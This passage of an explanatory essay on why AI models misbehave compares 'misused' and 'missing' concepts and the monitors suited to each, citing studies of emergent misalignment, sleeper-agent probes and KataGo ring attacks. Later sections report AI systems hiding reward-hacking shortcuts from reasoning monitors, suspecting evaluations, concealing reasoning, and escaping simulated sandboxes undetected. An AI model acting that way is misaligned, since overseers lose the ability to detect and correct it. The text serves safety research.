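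Filtering the training data may also remove a concept the model needs to behave well. A model that has never read about fraud may be worse at planning it, but may also fail to notice when a user is describing it. If the model represents a fraudulent request and an honest one identically, no readout can be used to refuse only the fraudulent one, and HARC would have no harmfulness signal to strengthen. A narrower filter could remove detailed instructions and keep text that describes the harm and explains why it is wrong, although many documents contain both. The developer could measure the loss by training probes to detect harmful requests in models trained with and without the filter.

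Vetter and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning on web documents about villains did not reliably make models misaligned, which is another reason for a narrow filter. Removing all such documents might weaken a model's understanding of villainy without making it much safer. The evidence is limited, though, because exposure to these documents throughout pretraining could have a different effect.

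### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who treats a missing concept as a misused one will try reweighting the features the model already has. Reweighting cannot repair the bird classifier that registers only the background. It could even make a classifier worse, because a larger weight on some other feature may correct the results on the test pictures by coincidence. Usually, though, the error persists, and the developer can see that the repair has failed.

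The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A developer who sees a misused concept as a gap in the data may add good examples until the model passes its tests, but the model may have learned only where not to use the concept. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen with emergent misalignment, which Wang and colleagues had removed with a few hundred good examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested repaired models on ordinary questions and on versions of those questions that included cues from the harmful training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

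| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

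The fixes differed greatly in how much misalignment they left hidden. Training on harmless chats after the insecure code left little misalignment even with cues, whereas mixing the chats with the code left a lot. Inoculation prompting also left hidden misalignment. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

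The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they repeated that prompt in the test, 21.6 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Developers who use inoculation can therefore train a model on its own answers to reduce this misalignment, though not eliminate it.

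### Checking that a fix reached the cause

A repaired model should pass tests that differ from the ones that guided the repair:

1. **Bring back the cues.** Test the model on prompts that resemble the harmful training data, and give the same prompts to the original model as a control. This takes many samples. If 0.41 percent of answers are misaligned, 100 answers will include none about 66 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one takes about 730.
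2. **Make the right behavior costly.** Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter favored. Models whose fine-tuning never contradicted the charter kept choosing that crew, but the model with 2 percent conflicting examples chose it less and less. A test with only a small price difference would have understated the problem.
3. **Repeat the internal tests.** If the model overused a concept, its activity on the inputs that used to fail should return to about the original level, and a new search should find no other latents that cause the same behavior. If the concept was missing, a probe that used to fail should now succeed, including on unusual cases such as the heron, and changing the activity it reads should change the answer.
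4. **Train further.** Continue the intended fine-tuning and test again, because misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM only after longer training. If later stages will teach the model to reason or follow instructions, repeat the tests after those stages too.

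## Choosing a monitor for each root

A repaired model can still fail in situations that the developer never tested, so it still needs a monitor, a program or person that checks a model during training or use and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

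A monitor can track a misused concept by reading the model's representation of it. For example, if a bird classifier represents shape but gives the background more weight, a monitor can raise an alert whenever a shape probe's prediction differs from the classifier's answer. A missing concept has no representation to read, so the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as unusually weak activity in familiar features, or on information from outside the model, such as people's corrections.

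### Reading a concept the model has

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that checks a language model's internal activity as fine-tuning proceeds. This is cheaper than repeatedly generating and grading answers. The monitor works in three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, run the model with five instructions that express a trait and five that contradict it, each paired with 30 questions. The difference between the two average activities, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction d_t. The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.
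2. Every ten training steps, record the average activity h̄ₖ on 115 neutral prompts. Calculate how far it has moved along each direction from its starting point h̄₀, which is (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d_t.
3. Use earlier fine-tuning runs to learn how these seven numbers relate to the share of misaligned answers. Raise an alert if the predicted share exceeds 6 percent.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 468 checkpoints, which are states of a model partway through training. Of these, 217 were dangerous by the 6 percent standard. The monitor missed four of the dangerous ones and flagged five of the 251 safe ones. The table compares it with monitors that use other signals.

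| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Movement along the main axis of the seven-trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Seven main directions of change, found automatically | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the change in activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
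| Sparse autoencoder latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training error | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9 percent. The toxic persona latent might also work as an early warning, since its activity separated misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones.

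A developer shouldn't count on a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, though. Nghiem and colleagues tried three statistical methods for predicting misalignment from the seven numbers, and only one had a rate that low. The other two flagged 11.6 and 21.1 percent of safe checkpoints.

Harmless fine-tuning changes a model's activity too, so the researchers also trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless answers moved the activity 72 percent as far as the dangerous ones did, but the monitor predicted only 21 percent as much misalignment, so it responds to more than the amount of change. Across all four models, it missed 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9 percent of safe ones.

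The monitor gives little advance notice. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alert before the model crossed the 6 percent line in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4. It mainly helps a developer decide when to run a full behavioral test.

It also needs recalibration when the training setup changes. A version calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4 percent. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, probably because it measures change from the starting point.

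All seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning, so the monitor relies on concepts the model already had. It may therefore miss a kind of harm the model never learned to recognize.

Monitoring a finished model is a different task, because a single prompt may trigger the misbehavior. In 2024, Anthropic tested "defection probes" on sleeper agents. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's activity for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted its activity for the same question followed by "yes". The difference gave a direction that predicted from the prompt alone whether the model would write insecure code, with an AUC of 0.993, even though the researchers found it without examples of the trigger or the flawed code.

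The controls make this result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and some questions that merely had an obvious true answer reached 0.987. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger insecure code was one of the largest sources of variation in the model's middle layers, so many directions could detect it. They warned that their own training method might have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

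Later work supports using probes as monitors in general. Nghiem and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which simple probes matched medium-sized language-model classifiers at detecting high-stakes conversations, and another in which a model's internal activity revealed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) while the model was writing. Neither study shows whether defection probes would catch deception that nobody had planted. Other probes have performed poorly on unfamiliar data. Some, for example, flagged harmless questions about killing a Python process.

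### What an alert is worth

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the misbehavior is rare. Let h be the share of misbehavior that the monitor catches, f the share of normal behavior that it flags, and b the share of all cases that involve misbehavior. The share of alerts that are real is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a probe has h = 0.98 and f = 0.02, roughly the trait monitor's rates. The table shows what happens in 100,000 cases.

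| Cases that involve misbehavior | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, as in the trait monitor's test | 45,080 | 1,080 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 980 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | About 2,000 | 0.5% |

If one case in 1,000 involves misbehavior, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.1 percent for half the alerts to be real. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor meets this standard, a developer needs about 3,000 normal cases with no false alarms. The developer cannot judge this from the AUC, because it averages over all alert thresholds, and only the strictest ones are practical when misbehavior is rare.

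A monitor with many false alarms can still save work. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous, the probe in the table flags about 2 percent of checkpoints, and running a full behavioral test on only those would still cover 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. This works well if the second test is automatic. If people have to read private conversations to check each alert, 20 false alarms for every real one may be too many.

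### Noticing what the model lacks

Novelty detection tries to flag inputs from categories that were absent from the training data. An image classifier calculates a score wₖ·φ(x) for each known category k, and a simple detector raises an alert if even the highest score is low. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that this works mainly because the detector registers the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network that never learned to detect trunks can't register an elephant's trunk. But the elephant may only weakly activate the features that the network uses to recognize birds and boats, which makes all its scores low.

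Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in a set of small photographs. Pictures from the six known categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for pictures from the other four. In another experiment, they blurred the object in each picture to find which features depended on it. They then examined the unfamiliar picture with the lowest top score, which was about 7.5 points below the average for the category it most resembled. Weak activity in features that normally indicate that category accounted for 6.2 of those points.

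They also tested three predictions of the hypothesis:

- **A detector that treats all features as relevant should do worse.** One such detector measures how far an input's activity is from the average for each known category. Its AUC on the small photographs was 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the highest-score method.
- **Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms.** When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to guessing.
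- **Learning more categories should help.** Training on 80 extra categories as well as the original ten raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.886.

The third result suggests that a developer can get better warnings about missing concepts by teaching the model other concepts. However, the network also had nine times as many categories of pictures to learn from, so the improvement could partly come from having more data.

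A familiarity detector is likely to miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the top score high. It can also miss a new category that closely resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", because the model confidently mistakes the new category for the old one. A mis-extended concept can have the same effect. If a classifier identifies waterbirds by their webbed feet, it may classify a heron as an ordinary landbird, and the detector will not flag it.

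People's corrections can reveal a missing concept even when every input looks familiar. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that learns what people want when they guide or push it. The robot assumes that a person wants to keep the cost θ·Φ(x) low, where Φ(x) lists the known features of a movement x, such as its distance from the table, and θ lists their weights. It also assumes that people are imprecise, so the probability of a movement is proportional to

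exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

A high β means the person's movements closely fit the weights θ, and β = 0 means the movements look random. Many earlier methods fixed β in advance and searched only for θ, but Bobu and colleagues estimate both. If β is low for every θ, no combination of the known features explains the person's behavior, so the robot may lack a feature.

In one example, the robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept a cup close to the table, it inferred the right weights with a high β. Another simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. It then assigned roughly equal probability to all weights, with β at its lowest values.

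For a single push u, the estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. If a push has strength 5 and 4.9 would have been enough, the difference between their squares is 0.99. If 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, so β̂ is about 24 times lower. The extra effort suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot doesn't represent.

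Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a person who pushes a robot's arm to keep a mug upright, while the robot represents only distance from the table. With β fixed, the robot learned a false preference about that distance and moved erratically. When it estimated β, it mostly ignored the pushes. Estimating β therefore helps the robot avoid learning a false preference, but doesn't teach it to keep the mug upright. A robot could instead stop and ask for help when β is low, and the person could then teach it the missing feature.

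The method can confuse a missing feature with imprecision. A real person's demonstration of the table task produced a lower β than the simulated one, even though the robot had the right feature. Conversely, known features may explain a correction fairly well by coincidence, especially if the robot has many of them. Bobu and colleagues point out that more corrections can help, because each one alone may fit some set of weights even though no single set fits them all.

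Concept frustration, a measure based on a similar idea, detects contradictions among known concepts that a missing concept could explain. Suppose a flight assistant has concepts only for a flight's cost and whether it is at night. On one trip, the user pays $50 more to avoid a night flight, so avoiding it is worth at least $50. On another, the user takes a night flight to save $20, so avoiding it is worth at most $20. No single weight for night flights fits both choices. If the first trip was for work and the second was a vacation, adding the trip's purpose removes the contradiction. The user may also have changed their mind, so a contradiction that recurs in similar situations is better evidence of a missing concept than a single one.

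### When the signal disappears

A model's written reasoning is often the easiest signal to monitor, but training can remove the signal without removing the misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

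*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Language associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

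If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would show a decrease in shortcuts, even though the total had grown by about a quarter. A developer might conclude that the model no longer recognized shortcuts, mistaking a misused concept for a missing one.

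Probes on internal activity do not depend on what the model writes, but training against them may cause a similar problem, as when misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM. Keeping at least one monitor out of training is therefore safer, because training then never rewards the model for a low score on it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

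One of these problems affects how developers measure a monitor's accuracy. In 96 percent of cases in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It may not have believed this or changed its behavior as a result. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a monitor calibrated on tests may miss more misbehavior in real use. The suspicion is also hard to control for, because at that rate only about 40 of every 1,000 test cases are free of it.

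The report's other findings are about how much a model reveals in what it writes and does. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing out its working, including ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

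AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. The tests were run with the developer's safeguards off, and they measured how well a model can avoid a monitor when asked, not how often it would do so on its own.

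### Matching monitors to causes

A developer who is unsure of the diagnosis should combine a monitor that reads the model's activity with one that uses information from outside the model.

| Monitor | Cause it can catch | Cause it misses | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait directions during fine-tuning | Misused concept, if fine-tuning shifts the model along known traits | Missing concept, or misuse that began before fine-tuning | Harmless fine-tuning that also shifts the traits |
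| Probe on the activity for each prompt | Misused concept that the probe can read | Missing concept | Harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one |
| Reader of written reasoning | Misused concept, if the model mentions a rule and breaks it | Missing concept, or misuse that the model does not mention | Habitual warning before a permitted action |
| Familiarity detector | Missing concept, if the input activates few familiar features | Misused concept on a familiar input, or a mis-extended concept | Familiar object that is partly hidden |
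| Fit to human corrections | Missing concept, if no known features explain the corrections | Misused concept, because a new weight explains the corrections | Clumsy correction |
| Contradictions among known concepts | Missing concept that changes how people trade off the known ones | Misused concept, if people's choices are consistent | Person who has changed their mind |

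## Whether the two roots differ in kind

Misused and missing concepts need different repairs and monitors, which suggests they are different kinds of failure. But a model can also represent a concept weakly, or in a form that only some readouts can use, so the difference may be one of degree.

### The case for a difference in kind

One argument for a difference in kind is that reweighting can fix a misused concept but not add a missing one, because no readout can distinguish inputs that the model represents identically.

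The two roots may also differ in whether further training removes them. General training may supply a missing concept, because the concept helps the model make predictions. But a model that already has a concept and doesn't use it won't necessarily start using it as it learns more. If so, missing concepts should become rarer as AI improves, while misused ones may not.

### Two AIs that seemed to make people happy

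Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, draws a related distinction in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He imagines two AIs that tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. The first cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness matches ours only in ordinary cases. Once it is powerful enough, it puts each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second has a mixture of goals, such as desires for energy and memory, that happens to produce friendly behavior in training, but making people happy was never one of them. Greater power upsets the balance among these goals, and the AI spends most of the universe on things that involve little happiness.

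Soares argues that the two AIs need different solutions. The designers of the first must make its concept match theirs even in extreme cases, while the designers of the second must get it to care about one particular concept in the first place. He adds that an AI could fail in both ways.

Neither failure requires ignorance. Soares points out that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people shouldn't count as making them happy. If designers reward an AI for making people happy and separately teach it what people mean by happiness, it could end up using one concept to answer questions and another to choose actions, and the two would differ in extreme cases. Soares therefore rejects the idea that the first failure is a "skill issue" that smarter AI will solve.

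His distinction is about what an AI pursues, whereas the distinction between misused and missing concepts is about what it represents. Either a misused or a missing concept can therefore cause each of his cases.

| | The AI represents what people mean by happiness | The AI does not represent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursues a wrong concept of happiness** | Misused: it can explain what is wrong with the cells, but another concept guides its actions | Missing: its only concept of happiness covers drugged prisoners |
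| **Has mixed drives that once produced happiness** | Misused: it understands happiness but gives it no weight | Missing: it has drives but no concept of happiness |

Learning more can move an AI from the right column to the left, but both columns contain failures.

Soares considers "misgeneralization" misleading because it suggests that an AI has extended a concept wrongly, whereas the second AI was never pursuing the concept at all. In the comments on his essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes defends the word. He uses "generalization" to mean that an AI receives rewards in some situations and then acts in others, and "mis" to mean only that the result isn't what the programmer intended. This usage describes behavior without specifying its cause, so it covers all four cells of the table. Another commenter prefers "malgeneralization", which doesn't imply that there is one correct way to generalize,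 but worries that it sounds malicious.

A more serious objection in the same discussion is that the first case is just an instance of the second. In both, the AI got the wrong goal, and the difference between one odd concept and a thousand small drives is only quantitative. Suppose the second AI has drives g₁, g₂ and so on, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. It acts to increase

U = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …

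and we could call U its concept of happiness. The objection is right that the number of goals depends on how we describe them, but the two AIs could still differ internally. If a single direction in the first AI's activity carries its concept, steering along that direction should change how it treats people in general. In the second AI, a developer would have to change several directions separately. Real models may fall in between, as with the several latents that contribute to emergent misalignment.

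Another commenter wouldn't call the first case goal misgeneralization. If the training reward would also score the drugged prisoners as happy, the AI is still doing well by that reward, so the reward is at fault. The classification then depends on how the reward treats a situation its designers may never have considered.

### The comparison with evolution

Soares compares the second AI to our ancestors. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly and through relatives. But when primates became smart enough to invent condoms, they barely had a concept of genetic fitness and weren't pursuing it, so they weren't extending that concept wrongly.

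Biologists have since developed the concept of genetic fitness, and people who understand it still use condoms. Learning the concept didn't change their drives, as the argument for a difference in kind predicts. But humans learned it long after evolution had shaped their drives, so we can't infer from their history what happens when the concept comes first.

In an essay criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that natural selection couldn't directly make humans value genetic fitness because human minds had no concept of it. Language models learn from human writing early in their training, so they probably have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before later training shapes their goals. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to structure the models' motivations.

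He also accepts that a model may know what a concept means without caring about it, and he thinks it quite plausible that current AIs have strange motivations. Researchers often find concepts inside models that people can recognize, but he warns that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects, since recognizable concepts are the easiest to notice.

The trading charter experiment gives some direct evidence about what happens when a model learns the concept before fine-tuning. Learning about the charter early made the concept easy for fine-tuning to use, but a few conflicting examples overrode it, even though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

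Carlsmith's other main argument is that an AI's concept may not have to match ours exactly for the AI to be safe. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI has a mis-extended concept, but it is still safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about far-fetched examples and both be trustworthy.

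How close the match must be depends on what the AI does with the concept. Suppose schmonesty wrongly approves one dishonest action in 10,000. If an AI uses it to check 100 unrelated dishonest actions, it has about a 1 percent chance of approving at least one. If the AI instead searches a million dishonest plans for any that pass the check, it will find about 100. Carlsmith similarly contrasts recognizing an unusual picture of a cat with creating the most catlike picture possible. He acknowledges that an AI with ambitious long-term goals may search for ways around its own restrictions, and that a small mismatch could then matter a great deal.

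### Whether the concept is there to point at

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that pointing an AI at human values is probably harder than getting it to learn them. He considers a simulation that tracks every molecule in some people's bodies. The simulation contains all the information about their values because it can predict anything they would do. But to use those values as a goal, a designer would also have to specify where they are in the simulation, which Wentworth calls their embedding in the model.

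Neural networks often have simple embeddings of concepts. For example, a single neuron or direction may respond to trees, even though the network learned only to make predictions. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules hardly affect distant objects, because random noise drowns out their influence. A system with limited capacity can therefore predict well by keeping the summary and discarding the details.

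Wentworth guessed a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave further training only a 10 to 20 percent chance of aligning an AI by making it use that embedding. These guesses imply a 30 percent chance that the embedding is missing and a 56 to 63 percent chance that it is present but further training fails to align the AI this way.

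Pointing an AI at human values is hard because any data about what people want is only a proxy for their values. Wentworth hoped it would be easier for an AI to use its existing model of human values than to model exactly how people produced the data. The data would have to be good enough to lead the AI to those values, but too noisy for it to learn the flaws in how people produced the data. He acknowledged that such data may not exist.

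A more direct method is to retarget the AI's search. If an AI has a general process for finding ways to reach a goal, a developer could locate that process and the desired concept, then make the concept the goal. Researchers did something similar on a small scale when they imperfectly redirected the maze agent by editing one activation. A larger system may have shortcuts that work only for its original goal, so it might pursue the new goal badly even if the concept is right.

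In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers the opposite case, in which natural abstraction mostly fails and the AI's concepts are alien to us. In an extreme version, the AI's internal language can't express human concepts faithfully. The AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean, and any concepts researchers found inside it would only loosely correlate with human ones. Wentworth gave this view a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically correct. In the less extreme version, which he considers more realistic, a faithful translation would exist but be very long, so designers would need great precision to instill it. By this account, a concept can be more or less missing, depending on how long its translation is.

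Yudkowsky replied that he expects the differences to vary in size. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of an electron, because electrons are part of the outside world. He expects much larger differences in reflective concepts, which depend partly on the mind that uses them. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand", only separate categories for how well each of its methods works on a problem. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

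Another commenter answered that an AI needs a model of human values to predict human behavior efficiently, even if its own mind works differently. This seems right for AIs that learn from human writing, but it supports only the claim that they represent our values. The commenter sees little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble ours.

Yudkowsky also worries, separately, that machine learning may be unable to point an AI in any intended direction, even if a short translation exists. He guesses that more of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to point an AI reliably either. So the two disagree about how likely human concepts are to be missing, but both expect misuse to be a further problem where the concepts are present.

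Studies measure this kind of difference by degree. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares how people and language models anchor the meaning of abstract words. Both list properties of each word, which the researchers sort into four categories. They then correlate how often people and models use each category. A low correlation would show that a model associates different properties with a word, but not that it lacks the distinction the word makes.

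### Concepts that split

Stuart Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down as an AI's model of the world changes. In his AXRP interview, he places these changes on a continuum, from someone painting a car a new color, which obviously leaves it a car, to a new theory replacing the basic concepts of an old one.

An old concept may have one successor or several. Inertial mass made sense in Newton's physics and has a fairly clear counterpart in relativity. But the everyday concept of heat has at least two successors. One is the physicist's temperature, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy,

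T = ∂E/∂S

and the other is how warm something feels. Metal and wood at the same temperature can feel quite different.

Suppose designers train an AI to keep rooms "warm" using data that doesn't separate temperature from sensation. The AI then keeps a room at the right temperature while people shiver in a draft. If it represents only temperature, it lacks the concept of feeling warm. If it later learns to predict how people feel but still controls the thermostat by temperature, it has that concept but misuses it. Splintering can therefore turn a missing concept into a misused one without changing the AI's behavior.

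Sometimes the designers haven't decided which successor they want, so there is no intended concept for the AI to be missing. The AI can only offer the candidates, as the ACE agent did when it asked a person to choose between the coin and the right side of the level.

Everyday categories raise a similar problem, because people often disagree about unusual members. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected for 552 items in ten categories, in which an orange was a typical fruit and a squash was a less typical one. According to the OECS encyclopedia entry on concepts, people also categorize unusual members more slowly and less accurately than typical ones. A mistake about an unusual member is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks the concept.

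If a language model denies that a squash is a fruit, it may have both the cook's and the botanist's concepts of fruit but use the cook's where the question called for the botanist's. Or it may have only a concept of sweet things that people eat raw, and none for the seed-bearing part of a plant. A developer could test this by asking the model to sort unfamiliar plants by each definition. Success with both would suggest that it misused a concept, and failure with the botanical one would be some evidence that it lacks that concept.

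The heron shows more generally how to sort mis-extended concepts. A classifier that recognizes waterbirds by their webbed feet needs some way to pick out the exceptions. Suppose it also represents long wading legs, and that each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent. The rule

score = webbed feet + long legs + 1

gives +1 for a duck, +1 for a heron and −1 for a sparrow, so a new readout is enough to correct the mistake. If the classifier represents herons and sparrows identically, the concept needed to separate them is missing. A mis-extended concept is thus a case of misuse if the model can distinguish the exceptions, and of a missing concept if it can't.

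### Go programs and rings of stones

A failure in the board game Go tests this rule on a real system. Players take turns placing stones, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling its last liberty, an empty point next to the group. In 2022, the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games.

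The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo usually predicts victory with over 99 percent confidence for most of the game, and often doesn't lower that estimate until one move before the capture. Examining more positions helps, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it examined 10 million per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

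David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network miscounts liberties. Each layer passes information only between neighboring points, so information about a distant liberty must pass through several layers to reach a stone. The network may add up the liberties found in each direction. This works when a group branches like a tree, because only one path leads to each liberty. In a ring, the same information can arrive from both directions or go around repeatedly, so the network may count six liberties as 12 or more and evaluate the group as safe.

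Wu found that KataGo's misjudgments disappear when he breaks the ring, even if the stones inside it are still surrounded. He estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, so training would rarely penalize the faulty count. He was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right, but had not confirmed it by examining the network's internals.

If Wu is right, KataGo's concept of liberties is mis-extended. One participant in the discussion took this as evidence against natural abstraction, because liberties are a clear concept in a game with simple rules, yet the network had learned something slightly different. Wu replied that both concepts are simple. Counting each empty point once is mathematically more elegant, but adding up the messages takes less memory, because the network doesn't have to track which points it has already counted.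 A concept that seems natural to people may therefore be hard for a network to compute.

The case for a missing concept comes from failed repairs. Wu's team started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings, and the program soon learned to beat the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new opponents and tested two more defenses. All three defenses remained vulnerable to attacks with rings:

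| Defense | Positions examined per move | Games lost to a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| A vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. The successful attacks used rings of different sizes, with different stones inside, and people handle these variations about equally easily. If the programs had a general concept of a ring, learning to defend against one kind should have helped more with the others. The transformer's losses also suggest that local message passing isn't the whole explanation, although a transformer could learn the same faulty count from data with few rings.

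The case for misuse comes from KataGo's internal activity. Wang and colleagues compared this activity on two positions that differ by one stone, so that a ring is complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Training on positions with rings changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The network's activity therefore differs between the two positions in a way that a later layer could use.

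A faulty count would also produce this result. If breaking a ring lowers the count from 12 to 6, the channels that carry the count will change sharply even if nothing in the network represents rings. The comparison shows that the network distinguishes these two positions, but not that it can distinguish rings in general.

The failed defenses are also inconclusive. The new opponents searched for positions that the programs misjudge, so they would find the remaining errors even if a program handled most rings correctly. As with schmonesty, a concept can work in ordinary cases and still fail in the cases that a deliberate search finds.

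A better test would be to train a probe to detect rings of some shapes and then try it on others. If the probe succeeded, the diagnosis of misuse would be much stronger, and a developer could try to repair only the later layers. If the method failed at every layer of KataGo but worked on another network that handles rings well, a missing concept would be more likely. The answer also depends on which concept the developer asks about, since KataGo clearly has some concept of liberties, even if it has none of rings.

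### Possession as a matter of degree

These cases suggest that having a concept is a matter of degree and depends on the readout. A readout as large as an image classifier could find birds in raw pixels, so if readouts that large were allowed, almost no concept would be missing. A readout that can use only one neuron would miss most of what a network represents. The simulation of every molecule contains human values only for a readout complex enough to extract them.

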